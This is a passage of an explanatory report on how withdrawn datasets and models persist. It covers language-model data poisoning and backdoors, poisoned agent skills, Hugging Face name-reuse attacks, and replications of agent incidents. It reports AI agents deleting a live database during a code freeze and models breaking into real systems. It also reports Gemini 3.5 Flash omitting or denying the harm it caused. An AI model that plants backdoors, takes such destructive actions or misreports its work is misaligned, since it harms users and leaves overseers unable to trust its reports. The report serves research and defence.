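These totals count uses, so a paper that used several datasets or models is counted more than once. The calculation assumes that papers outside the sample used the data as often as those in it, and chance alone could shift either total by several dozen. The true totals may well be higher, because the team could not find every derivative and compiled its lists in December 2020, before the search engine it used had indexed all of that year's papers.

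Publication delay is a bigger difficulty. A paper from early 2020 may describe experiments finished before April 2019. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers may have obtained the data after the withdrawal. They add that others may have started earlier and never heard about it, or already had a paper under review. The totals therefore can't show how many people ignored the withdrawals. Papers from 2022 or later would be better evidence, because few projects from before April 2019 would still have been unpublished by then.

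The team's earlier blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, reports a count without scaling, though the delay still affects it. At least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data came out after the takedown, which the post dates to June 2019. At least 116 of them used derived datasets.

Neither count shows whether use of both datasets would have grown even faster if the originals had stayed online. But the data's availability doesn't depend on when papers were published, and anyone who wanted DukeMTMC-ReID could still download it.

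### Blank pages and missing reasons

Withdrawing a dataset can reduce harm even when copies survive, by persuading people not to use them. MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC were withdrawn with little attempt to do this. MS-Celeb-1M's website was left with only filler text, and DukeMTMC's address returned an error. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", which gave people with copies no reason to delete them.

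One of DukeMTMC's creators apologized in Duke's student newspaper, saying that the project had broken the university's research rules by recording outdoors and by releasing the data without protections. Researchers at other universities were unlikely to read the apology, and nothing appeared at the dataset's own web address. Neither withdrawal asked people to stop using the data.

The licences disappeared along with the websites. Microsoft's licence prohibited redistributing MS-Celeb-1M or anything derived from it, so it would have helped anyone trying to get a copy taken down. Peng and colleagues could find the licence only in a web archive.

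The team also found five Reddit posts from people looking for the withdrawn data. One was from a student who needed DukeMTMC for a thesis because the papers in the field all used it. In two of the posts, the writers mentioned the privacy investigations and asked for a copy anyway, so a better explanation of the withdrawal would not have deterred everyone.

The creators of Tiny Images, a dataset withdrawn over offensive labels and lack of consent, gave much clearer instructions, asking researchers to stop using it and delete any copies. Peng and colleagues recommend such explicit notices, but they didn't count later uses of Tiny Images, so their study can't show how much difference the request made. Other researchers have also proposed standard notices for withdrawn datasets, which would at least make such requests easier to find.

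### A dataset still at its old address

In 2013 Karl Ricanek, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, announced a dataset of images of 38 transgender people. The images came from YouTube videos in which people documented the effects of hormone therapy, and Ricanek wanted face recognition software to identify the same person before and after treatment. After critical news coverage in 2017, he took down the web page about the dataset. He said that he had shared only links to the videos and had stopped in 2014.

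Neither statement was accurate, according to Kayser-Bril's article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, *Face recognition data set of trans people still available online*. In April 2021 the dataset was still on the file-sharing service Dropbox, and anyone with the link could download it without a password. It contained the videos themselves, including some that their owners had since deleted from YouTube or made private.

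The article describes how Keyes and Austin, in *Feeling fixes*, used a public records request to obtain about 90 of the project's emails. They found that other researchers were still receiving access to the dataset as late as 2017. Many recipients passed it on to students and colleagues without oversight. Only one of the 16 people who received it for reuse felt uneasy and decided not to work with it.

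Ricanek had taken down the dataset's web page, but the data stayed at its original address, where it should have been easiest to remove. Everyone who had received the data also still had it.

Kayser-Bril puts the dataset's size at about 10,000 pictures, while Keyes and Austin put it at over a million. Either way, the dataset harms the same 38 people, and those who deleted their videos had good reason to think the footage was gone.

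### LAION-5B and its cleaned reissue

LAION, a nonprofit that publishes data for AI research, withdrew LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.8 billion web links to images, with captions. Developers used the list to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. It contains no images itself, as LAION (2023) pointed out. In December 2023, Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that he had confirmed 1,008 live links in the dataset to known or likely images of child sexual abuse.

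LAION took down the dataset and the derivatives it knew of and could reach. It asked everyone else to delete their copies or remove the suspect links. It also complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although the Stanford Internet Observatory, where Thiel worked, had known for weeks or months.

The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on August 30, 2024. Child protection organisations gave LAION digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which let it find matching links without opening them (LAION, 2024). LAION removed 2,236 links, including the original 1,008, and thinks most of the others were already dead.

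The reissue also lets people clean old copies and derivatives by comparing them with Re-LAION-5B and deleting any entries missing from it. Tens of millions of entries are missing, nearly all of them harmless, because LAION also removed other material that its filters had marked as suspicious. The comparison therefore doesn't reveal which links led to abuse images. This method works only if people with copies choose to use it, and LAION gives no figure for how many have.

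Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on the old version. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised LAION's work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images. In his 2023 report, he had already recommended ending distribution of image generators trained on LAION-5B "where feasible", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

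Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, nonetheless stayed on Hugging Face for more than eight months after the report. Stanford had called it the most popular model for generating explicit images. The AI company Runway removed it a few days after a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why it was still available, and one day before Re-LAION-5B came out. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. Like Microsoft's statement about MS-Celeb-1M, this explanation gave people who had downloaded the model no reason to stop using it.

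Finding the other affected models is also difficult. PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos* notes that many image generators derive from LAION's data in some way, but it isn't always clear which ones. It is also unclear how much of a model's ability to produce abuse images comes from the few illegal pictures in its training data, so retraining on the cleaned list might not remove that ability.

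In 2025 investigators found a similar problem in NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images for training software to detect nudity. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that nearly 680 of the images were known or suspected images of abuse, or other harmful images of minors. The centre sent a removal notice to Academic Torrents, which had offered the dataset since 2019, and the images the centre identified are no longer available there.

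The centre also reviewed 50 research projects connected with NudeNet. Of these, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used a classifier trained on it, so removing the images left most of those projects unaffected. The AI Incident Database's description of *Incident 1349* ends with the dataset's removal. Ending there may be reasonable for the classifier, which detects nudity and doesn't display the images, but researchers who had downloaded the dataset could still have them.

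### Clinical data that nobody can trace

Sometimes a publisher retracts a paper while the data behind it stays online. Gibson, White and colleagues investigated two popular datasets on Kaggle, a Google-owned site where anyone can upload data, in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*. The datasets supposedly contain patient records, and researchers have used them to build models that predict strokes and diabetes. There is almost no information about where the records came from. They have thousands of duplicates and suspiciously few missing values, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, and the patients may not be real.

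By July 2026, 125 peer-reviewed studies were known to have used one of the datasets, according to the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2026), where Gibson works. There was evidence that three of the resulting models had been used in clinical practice, and 86 review articles had cited the models. Journals had retracted seven of the papers.

Gibson and his co-authors want Kaggle to remove both datasets. Kaggle told Retraction Watch that the datasets did not break its rules and that artificial data is a legitimate way to test software, though not a basis for medical decisions. That is a fair defence of hosting artificial data only if people who download it can tell that it may be artificial.

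Retracting a paper doesn't stop a clinic from using the model it describes. At least two of the models have public websites, and a doctor who uses one of these sites might never see the retraction notice. A dataset can also seem credible because other papers have used it. When Gibson and a colleague questioned one study's data, an author replied by citing 25 other articles that had used the same dataset. The journal later retracted the study.

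Retraction Watch also describes a paper on detecting strokes from photographs, which used two other Kaggle datasets. One is no longer on the site. The other was still available, even though its supposed stroke patients included Sylvester Stallone and George Clooney.

### Experiments with poisoned data

There is no sign that anyone designed the Kaggle datasets to mislead. Researchers study deliberate poisoning by adding harmful text to training data themselves and comparing the resulting models with models trained without it.

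Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, added false medical information to The Pile, a large collection of text that developers use to train language models. This Week Health's *Study Reveals Alarming Vulnerability of AI to Medical Misinformation* (2025) reports that making as little as 0.001 percent of the data false was enough to do significant damage.

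The poisoned models gave more harmful answers but could still do well on common tests, according to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*. A developer who investigated a suspected attack by rerunning those tests could therefore close the incident while the model was still giving dangerous advice. Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships, which could catch some errors without changing the model.

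The percentage of training data that is poisoned can give the wrong idea of how much work an attacker has to do. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They gave the larger models proportionally more text, as developers usually do, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. The phrase was supposed to make the model produce nonsense, which is harmless and easy to measure.

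The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet they were still vulnerable to the same 250 documents. Those documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training text for a model with 13 billion weights.

The result also applies to cleaning up a poisoned dataset, where success depends on how many poisoned documents remain, even if 99 percent have been removed. If an attacker planted 500 documents and the dataset's owner removed half of them, the remaining 250 could still be enough to create the backdoor in the next model.

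The backdoor in these experiments made models produce nonsense, which is a simple behaviour. A more complicated behaviour might need more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a safe assistant, and earlier studies of that question were inconclusive.

### Removing data from a trained model

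If a training procedure A turns a dataset D into a model's weights θ, then

θ = A(D)

Deleting harmful records from a dataset does not change the parameters of a model already trained on it. To get a model that never learned from those records, the developer would have to train one on the dataset without them.

The most dependable way to remove the influence of withdrawn or poisoned data from a model is to retrain it without that data. Retraining a large model is expensive, and the developer has to know which records to leave out. The developer also still has to withdraw the old model and warn anyone who downloaded it. If the whole dataset was the problem, as with MS-Celeb-1M, the developer also needs other data to train on.

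A cheaper option is to continue training the existing model on clean data. Souly and colleagues tried this with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text. One version of the backdoor weakened faster than another at first but ended up stronger, so a developer who saw a backdoor weaken would have trouble predicting when it would be gone.

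Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular data from a model without training it again from scratch. Some change the finished model until it no longer gives the unwanted answers, but this may only hide what it has learned. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) cites research in which private information still leaked after unlearning, and other work in which apparently forgotten behaviour quickly returned.

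Abdullah X's method is exact, but the developer has to prepare for it before training. During training, the system records the order of the data, the random numbers and the other settings, and saves copies of the unfinished model. To delete some records, the developer goes back to a copy saved before any of them were used. The system then repeats the rest of the training with the same settings but gives the deleted records no weight.

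In tests on models with up to 2.8 billion weights, the method's result matched, bit for bit, that of a separate run of the same training without the records. However, the method can't be used on most existing models because their developers did not keep the necessary logs.

Restarting training from just before the first deleted record may also save little work. If k deleted records are scattered at random through the training data, the first appears, on average, a fraction 1/(k + 1) of the way through. With 99 records, that is 1 percent of the way through, so the developer would have to repeat about 99 percent of the training. The method saves more when the deleted records all appear late.

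Another approach is to divide the data among several smaller models and combine their answers, so that deleting a record means retraining only one of them. Developers have to choose this approach before training, too.

An outsider can't confirm unlearning just by inspecting the finished weights, because the weights don't prove whether the developer ever used a particular record. An auditor would have to examine the deletion process. Poisoning makes this harder, because a responder may know that a model has a backdoor without knowing which documents caused it.

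### Orders to delete a model

Courts and regulators can require a company to delete models as well as data. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company it had accused of misleading users about face recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete users' photographs and the models it had developed with them.

Such an order can remove models that a dataset's creator cannot. Microsoft could take down MS-Celeb-1M, but it had no direct control over models that other people had trained on it. The threat of losing a valuable model also gives companies a reason to check their data before using it.

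An order to delete a model can end its use completely if the company runs it only on its own servers, but not if other people have downloaded the weights. The regulator also has to establish which models were trained on the data, which is difficult without good records. Deletion doesn't repair past harm, such as a wrong diagnosis or a mistaken identification.

### Skills that outlast their source records

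Some AI agents learn without changing their weights. They keep records of past tasks and turn the useful ones into skills, which are reusable instructions like those people share on ClawHub. If an attacker plants a harmful record, the agent may write a harmful skill from it, and deleting the record does not delete the skill.

In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this at the Chinese technology company Tencent. They gave an agent system 65 poisoned records that presented harmful actions as ordinary work, such as describing data theft as a backup. The system turned them into 264 skills, about four per record.

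The team then tried 25 tasks designed to set off the harmful behaviour. With the skills available, ten tasks (40 percent) triggered it. After the team deleted the source records, eight (32 percent) did.

Ying and colleagues describe this as 80 percent persistence, which is eight divided by ten. The figure is imprecise, since one more or one fewer task would change it by ten percentage points. The small drop may be due to chance, because the skills themselves were still there, so the test can't show that deleting the records helped. It does support the more basic point that harmful skills can keep working without their sources.

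The test also used only one language model, and the agent didn't carry out the tasks on real services. The team counted a task as triggered if the system chose a skill that automated checks flagged as harmful. A real agent might have refused to follow some of those skills, and the checks might have missed other harmful ones.

Responders could find the leftover skills harder to detect than the poisoned records. A language model acting as a judge flagged 98.5 percent of the records as malicious but only 11.4 percent of the skills made from them, partly because the skills had harmless-looking names and descriptions.

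Harmful skills are easier to remove than harmful behavior in a model's weights, because someone can delete them without retraining. To identify which skills to delete, the system would need to log which records each skill came from.

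## How to tell whether two artifacts are the same

Responders need a rule for what qualifies as a copy before they can delete or count the remaining copies of a withdrawn artifact. A count of forks, such as AIR's 413 for TrojanPony, leaves out copies that people uploaded as new repositories.

Suppose x is the withdrawn artifact and y is something a responder has found elsewhere. Any of these rules could decide whether y is a copy:

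- Same name: y has the same name as x.
- Same bytes: y's files are identical to x's.
- Similar content: s(x, y) ≥ τ, where s is a similarity score and τ is a threshold that someone has to choose.
- Known descent: records show that somebody made y from x, directly or in several steps.

A rule for matching artifacts can miss a real copy, which then stays in use, or flag a harmless artifact, which a registry might then delete.

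### Names that change hands

Names are easy to compare, and advisories usually identify an artifact by name. Searching by name works well on a PyPI mirror, because packages there keep the names they had on PyPI. But it misses renamed copies, such as the Civitai models that reappeared as "Test model", and it flags unrelated artifacts that share a name.

A name can also pass from one artifact to another. On Hugging Face, a model's full name consists of its owner's account name and the model's own name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a study for Unit 42, showed that after an owner deletes an account, anyone who registers the account name again can upload a different model under the old full name. Any program that requests the model by that name then receives the new owner's model.

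If the original owner deleted the account without transferring the model, requests for the model fail until someone registers the name again, so users have a chance to notice. Users get no such warning when an owner moves a model to another account, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and their programs keep working. If the owner then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the stranger's model takes precedence over the redirect, and the programs keep working but use the stranger's model.

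Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both catalogues still listed models whose owners had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded their own model under the listed name. When they deployed the listed model, the service fetched their model instead, and code inside it gave them access to the environment where the model ran. They removed the code afterwards.

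Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that requested models under names anyone could have registered. They proved in tests that the substitution was possible, but they do not report any criminal use of it.

The researchers notified Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products*. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose owners have disappeared and prevents customers from deploying them. Saraf and Balassiano describe no equivalent change at Microsoft. Google's scan doesn't protect projects that download models directly from Hugging Face.

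Hugging Face could prevent the problem by never releasing a deleted account's name, but it seems to reserve only some of them. The security company Legit Security reported a similar weakness in 2023. Its *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted* describes taking over "sberbank-ai", the former name of an account whose models had more than 250,000 downloads. According to The Information, Hugging Face said that it automatically retired the old names of its most popular models. However, it blocked "sberbank-ai" by hand, and only after Legit Security complained.

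Two years later, Saraf and Balassiano could still register abandoned names. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a security study with data up to December 2025, also found that Hugging Face let people reuse the names of deleted accounts. Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* explains how to rename or transfer a model but gives no rule for reserving the old name. In a 2026 forum thread, *How to change your username*, a user searched the public documentation but could not find out whether an organisation's old name keeps redirecting after a change, or for how long. There is no public sign that Hugging Face now reserves every deleted name, though it may have tightened its practice without announcing it.

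Users can protect themselves by pinning a model to one exact revision, using an identifier computed from its contents. Someone else who registers the model's name cannot reproduce that identifier, so the download fails instead of delivering the wrong model.

### Web addresses with other owners

Web addresses have the same weakness as names. Hugging Face gives each Space (a browser-based AI tool) an address that joins the account name and the Space's name with a hyphen. Gu and colleagues noticed that two Spaces can therefore have the same address. For example, the addresses of a Space called "name" under the account "user-space" and a Space called "space-name" under the account "user" both begin with "user-space-name".

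If two Spaces would have the same address, Hugging Face adds random characters to the newer one's address, but not if the older Space has already been deleted. Someone could therefore wait for the owner to delete the older Space and then claim its address. Any website that had embedded the old Space would then display the new one without the website's owner changing anything.

Some skills contain addresses that their authors never controlled. A programmer may invent a placeholder address for an example without checking who owns it. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company Manifold Security found such domains sending visitors to scams. The domains appeared in 349 skills and 359,000 files on GitHub. The redirects were cloaked, meaning that they showed different things to different visitors, and Manifold observed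 them on Macs.

The skill writers and the domain owners used the same address for different purposes, much as two Hugging Face users can give different models the same name. Manifold counted places where the domains appear, not people who reached a scam, and many of the files containing them may never lead anyone to open the address. Skill writers can avoid the problem by using example.com, which is permanently reserved for documentation.

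### Hashes and exact copies

A cryptographic hash identifies a file by its contents instead of its name. It is a short code of fixed length that a program calculates from every byte of the file, so identical files always have identical hashes. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a code of 64 characters. This table gives the first eight for three tiny files:

| File | Contents | Start of the SHA-256 hash |
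|---|---|---|
| Original | hello | 2cf24dba |
| Exact copy under a new name | hello | 2cf24dba |
| Copy with one byte changed | Hello | 185f8db3 |

An exact copy of a file has the same hash as the original, whatever its name or location. Changing a single byte produces a completely different hash, so comparing hashes can't show that two files are almost the same.

Responders can share hashes of harmful files without sharing the files. The checksums on Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted Civitai models were SHA-256 hashes, according to 404 Media. Responders can also use a hash to find a harmful file inside a package with a new name. For example, a search for the hashes of posthog-node's two malicious files would have found the Java version.

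Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so false matches come mainly from comparing the wrong file. A malicious skill might include a standard licence file that also appears in thousands of harmless projects, so the responder needs the hash of the harmful file itself.

Matching a whole repository is harder than matching a file. GitHub and Hugging Face both use Git, which gives each saved version an identifier that depends on the project's history as well as its files. A GitHub fork keeps the history and the identifiers. When someone duplicates a model or dataset with Hugging Face's button, the site squashes the copy's history into a single saved version, according to Hugging Face's *Next Steps*. The copy has a new identifier, even though all its files match the original's.

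Duplicated Spaces keep their history, which should make harmful copies easier to trace. Gu and colleagues found 27 AI apps with backdoors on Hugging Face and two similar sites. Some had been there for more than a year and had spread through the sites' duplication features.

A hash check misses every altered copy. Compressing a model changes its weights, so a list of the originals' hashes would not match any of the repackaged versions that volunteers make. Even saving the same weights in a different file format changes the hash. Anyone who knows a registry is checking hashes can evade the check by adding a space to a text file.

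### Similarity scores

Similarity scores can find altered copies, but each kind of artifact needs its own measure.

For text, a simple score compares the phrases in two documents. If A and B are the sets of phrases, the score is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two SKILL.md files share 190 phrases and each has ten that the other lacks, they share 190 of 210 distinct phrases, for a score of about 0.90. Renaming a skill would barely lower the score. Translating the file or asking a language model to rephrase it could bring the score close to zero without changing the instructions' effect.

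This method can also flag the legitimate artifact that a fake imitates. A search for anything similar to one of TrojanPony's fakes might return the legitimate skill too. Responders could reduce these mistakes by searching only for the lines that the attacker added.

Tools that compare code often ignore comments, spacing and variable names, and compare the programs' structure instead. They can match a program to its copy even after someone has renamed every variable, but they may also match two programs whose authors started from the same template.

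A perceptual hash, unlike a cryptographic hash, gives similar images similar codes. A basic version shrinks an image to an eight-by-eight grid and records whether each square is brighter than the average, producing 64 ones and zeros. Two images count as similar if only a few of these digits differ. Resizing an image or saving it at lower quality changes the code little. Cropping moves the contents to different squares, so this version might fail to match a cropped dataset such as DukeMTMC-ReID to the original footage.

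A model's weights are a list of numbers, and one way to compare two such lists, a and b, is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 if they are proportional and usually close to 0 if they are long and unrelated. Suppose a model had only four weights: 0.213, −0.482, 0.917 and 0.058. Rounding them to one decimal place gives 0.2, −0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The file's hash is completely different, but the cosine similarity between the original and rounded weights is 0.999. Quantization does much the same to billions of weights.

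This comparison requires access to both models' weights, and the models must have the same internal structure. Someone could also rearrange a model's neurons without changing its answers, which would lower the score unless the investigator first put the neurons back in matching order.

If a model is available only through a website, investigators have to work from its answers. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes watermarks, which a developer adds to a model, from fingerprints, which are features the model already has. A watermark is useful only if the developer added it beforehand, so responders will often depend on fingerprints.

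*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) and *Stemma* (2026) study how to tell whether a suspected model derives from a known one. The test in *Stemma* requires the original model's scores for possible next words, but only ordinary text answers from the suspected copy. It assumes that nobody has modified the copy to recognise the test questions or change its answers to them. That assumption is reasonable if the copy comes from a volunteer who compresses popular models, but less so if it comes from someone who is already hiding a model's purpose.

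Another test relies on the order of a model's training examples. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) explains that later examples partly overwrite the effects of earlier ones, so a finished model retains traces of the order. Because developers shuffle the examples at random, an independently trained model is unlikely to show the same traces. The developer of a withdrawn model can run this test if the training records still exist, but an outside responder probably can't.

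Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms in a large search. Suppose a registry has 1.86 million models, of which 50 derive from a withdrawn one. A test that finds all 50 but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 unrelated models would return about 1,910 results. Fewer than 3 percent of them would be real derivatives, so someone would have to check the results before the registry deleted anything.

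### Records of descent

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped how the roughly 1.86 million models on Hugging Face were related. A model's page can have a tag that gives the full name of its parent, the model it was made from. The researchers followed these tags to build family trees. One tree began with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contained 146 derivatives across five generations. Some other trees contained chains nearly 40 generations long.

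A complete record of which models were derived from which would let responders find compressed and retrained versions of a withdrawn model, whatever their names and hashes. It would also include some harmless models, because a developer may have removed the fault while training a derivative. Descent from a withdrawn model is therefore a good reason to inspect a model, but not always to delete it.

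Nobody knows how many relationships between models are missing from Hugging Face's records. Laufer and colleagues counted only those the site had logged, and they acknowledge that many other models may be related. They found 191,072 fine-tuning links (fine-tuning is further training for a particular purpose), or about one for every ten models. Some of the other nine are originals and others are related in different ways, such as by compression, so they do not all have undeclared parents.

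About a third of the models had no model card, the document that describes a model and its uses. Missing cards were much more common among models with no recorded relatives. A model with no recorded parent may therefore have one that nobody documented.

Small gaps in the records add up over several generations. If uploaders recorded 90 percent of parents, and the omissions were random, a chain of five links would be complete 59 percent of the time (0.9^5), and a chain of 20 links only 12 percent of the time.

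The tags identify parents by name, so they are also vulnerable to name reuse. If the parent's owner deletes the account and a stranger uploads another model under the same name, the derivatives' tags will point to the stranger's model. Recording the parent's hash as well would prevent this.

A derivative can lose its parent model's warnings even where the tags are complete. Laufer and colleagues found that, on average, a parent's model card was about twice as long as its child's. About 30 percent of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The child's licence differed from its parent's in 15 percent of recorded cases, often by dropping restrictions. People who see only a derivative's page may therefore miss a warning on the withdrawn model's page.

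Links between models and their training data are even less complete. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis finding that only 14 percent of 159,000 Hugging Face models disclosed their training datasets. Most of those models' pages would therefore not help someone trace the use of a withdrawn dataset.

### Finding an undeclared parent

To find the unrecorded parent of a fine-tuned model, an investigator could first check the file that describes the model's structure, including the sizes of its vocabulary and internal layers. Fine-tuning usually leaves most of these dimensions unchanged, so a model with different dimensions is unlikely to be the parent. The investigator could then compare weights with only the remaining candidates, which would be much faster than comparing them with every model on the site.

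The descriptive data on a model's page are a poorer guide. Laufer and colleagues compared these data and found that models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, but that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. An investigator who chose the closest match would probably find the right family but could easily mistake a sibling for the parent.

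Similarity also doesn't show which of two models came first, since the score is the same in both directions. Upload dates can help, but a withdrawn original that is re-uploaded will have a later date than derivatives made before its removal. Hugging Face's dates also don't help with models uploaded before March 2, 2022, because the site gave them all that date.

### Four cases compared

The table below applies all four rules to different kinds of copies and derivatives. The renamed skill has a new name in its SKILL.md file but is otherwise unchanged. Only records of descent could link every case to its source, and only if somebody has kept them.

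| Case | Same name | Same bytes | Similar content | Known descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fork | Partly: the project name matches but the account name differs | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the person used the site's fork button |
| Renamed skill | No | Partly: SKILL.md differs but any scripts match | Yes | Only if the person who copied it recorded the source |
| Compressed model | Usually not, though the new name may include the old one | No | Yes, if both sets of weights are available | Yes, if the uploader tagged the parent |
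| Model trained on withdrawn data | No | No | Not directly, though the model may have memorised recognisable examples | Only if the developer disclosed the dataset |

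## The same failure in later models

Comparing names, files or weights can reveal copies and derivatives of a withdrawn artifact, but not recurrence, where a new system independently makes the same mistake. Deleting every copy does not prevent recurrence if the cause is how developers train models or how people deploy them.

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the live database of the business community SaaStr during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The agent's development work shared a database with the live site. Any other agent in that position could make the same mistake, and there was no malicious file to take down.

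Recurrence can also go unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth later, although that case dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. All four happened in one outside partner's tests, which were connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration. Withdrawing Opus 4.6 would not have prevented another of the four cases, which involved a newer model, Mythos 5, because the misconfiguration would have remained.

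Responders can search for surviving copies. To test whether the failure recurs, someone has to recreate the situation and run a current model in it. Catalogues such as the Agent Incident Registry do not do this.

### From incident reports to 108 replications

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes the most extensive test of this kind. Its system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to find reports of incidents and recreate the incidents offline with invented data.

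The team collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and checked each against the most detailed source available. It corrected 76 records, could not confirm seven, and found that two contradicted their sources. In one of those two, an AI agent had reportedly deleted a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation blamed human error. Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 qualified for rebuilding, mainly because an action the agent chose had caused the harm. The team sorted these into 38 classes by setting and cause, picked the best-documented cases in each class, and added others. This produced 108 replications of 96 incidents, at $3.28 each.

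Each replication has an incident version, which contains the hazard that the original report blames. Nearly all also have a control, which is meant to remove only that hazard. In the Replit replication, the agent has to fix a bug during a code freeze. In the incident version, running the project's tests wipes 1,206 records from the live database, while in the control the tests use a temporary database. The effect of the hazard on a given model is

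P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)

After each session (one run of a model on one version), ordinary code checks files, databases and sent messages to determine whether harm occurred. The agents' own accounts would have been unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of its 136 harmful sessions.

Another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions. The overall harm rates were almost the same (11 of 30 sessions against 11 of 33), but the two sets agreed in only six of the 11 cases on whether the incident recurred. The study's overall rates are therefore more reliable than its result for any particular incident.

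### Harm rates in five models

The main runs comprised 6,439 finished sessions, including some that tested defences. Five models from four vendors ran each version three times:

| Model | Vendor | Harm with the hazard | Harm in the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | OpenAI | 18% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 19% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | OpenAI | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 31% | 1% |
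| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 33% | 0% |

The control rates are rounded, so 0% does not always mean no harm. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in one of its 549 control sessions. In seven replications, the control differed from the incident version in some other way, which may explain part of the difference in harm rates.

Differences between replications explained 75 percent of the variation in harm rates, while differences between the five models explained only 2 percent. Changing the environment would therefore usually help more than replacing one of these models with another. For example, in one replication, a tool changed after it had been approved. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended on the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it depended on a hash of the tool's description, which the system checked at every call.

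Reminding the agent of a rule reduced harm much less. When the team repeated the rule in the user's message, the harm rate stayed between 67 and 80 percent on the replications that each model failed most often. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence cut harm to one of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the rate was as high as 62 percent for some other models.

Wang and colleagues also audited a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. On the 63 replications that gave results, it caused harm in 12 percent of incident sessions, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the five main models on the same replications. It avoided five mistakes that at least four of the earlier models had repeated. The other 45 replications gave no result, 30 of them because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies. Auditing one model costs between $0.54 and $47 at list prices, so cost should not prevent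 testing.

These rates may not match those of real products, since nearly all the sessions used the team's own simple agent program. The team also ran two commercial coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, on ten replications of destructive actions. Each caused harm in three of 30 sessions, close to the three and four sessions for the same models in the team's program.

### What counts as reproducing an incident

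The study reports that it reproduced 89 percent of its replications. A replication counts as reproduced if at least one incident session causes harm, even if every other session is safe, so this figure measures something different from the harm rates of 18 to 33 percent.

A typical replication ran five models three times each, so it had 15 chances to get the label. If the true harm rate were 5 percent in every session, the chance of at least one harmful session would be 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54 percent. The same label also covers a replication in which the five models caused harm in 14 of 15 sessions. That replication was based on an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into Australian government health portals. Someone deciding whether to close an incident needs the harm rate as well as the label.

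Wang and colleagues call a replication "supported" if a statistical test finds significantly more harm with the hazard than without it. In the main runs, 32 replications met this standard, 23 caused harm but did not meet it, two caused harm but had no control, and 51 caused no harm.

The main models therefore reproduced the failure in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53 percent. The team then investigated the other 51 and reproduced the failure in 39 of them, which raised the total to 89 percent. Of those 39, 23 worked unchanged with older or weaker models, which suggests that newer models no longer make some of these mistakes. The other 16 worked only after the team changed the replication, for example by giving the agent more turns or restoring a detail of the product that the report had left out. The 53 percent figure is more relevant to whether an incident could happen again with a recent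 model.

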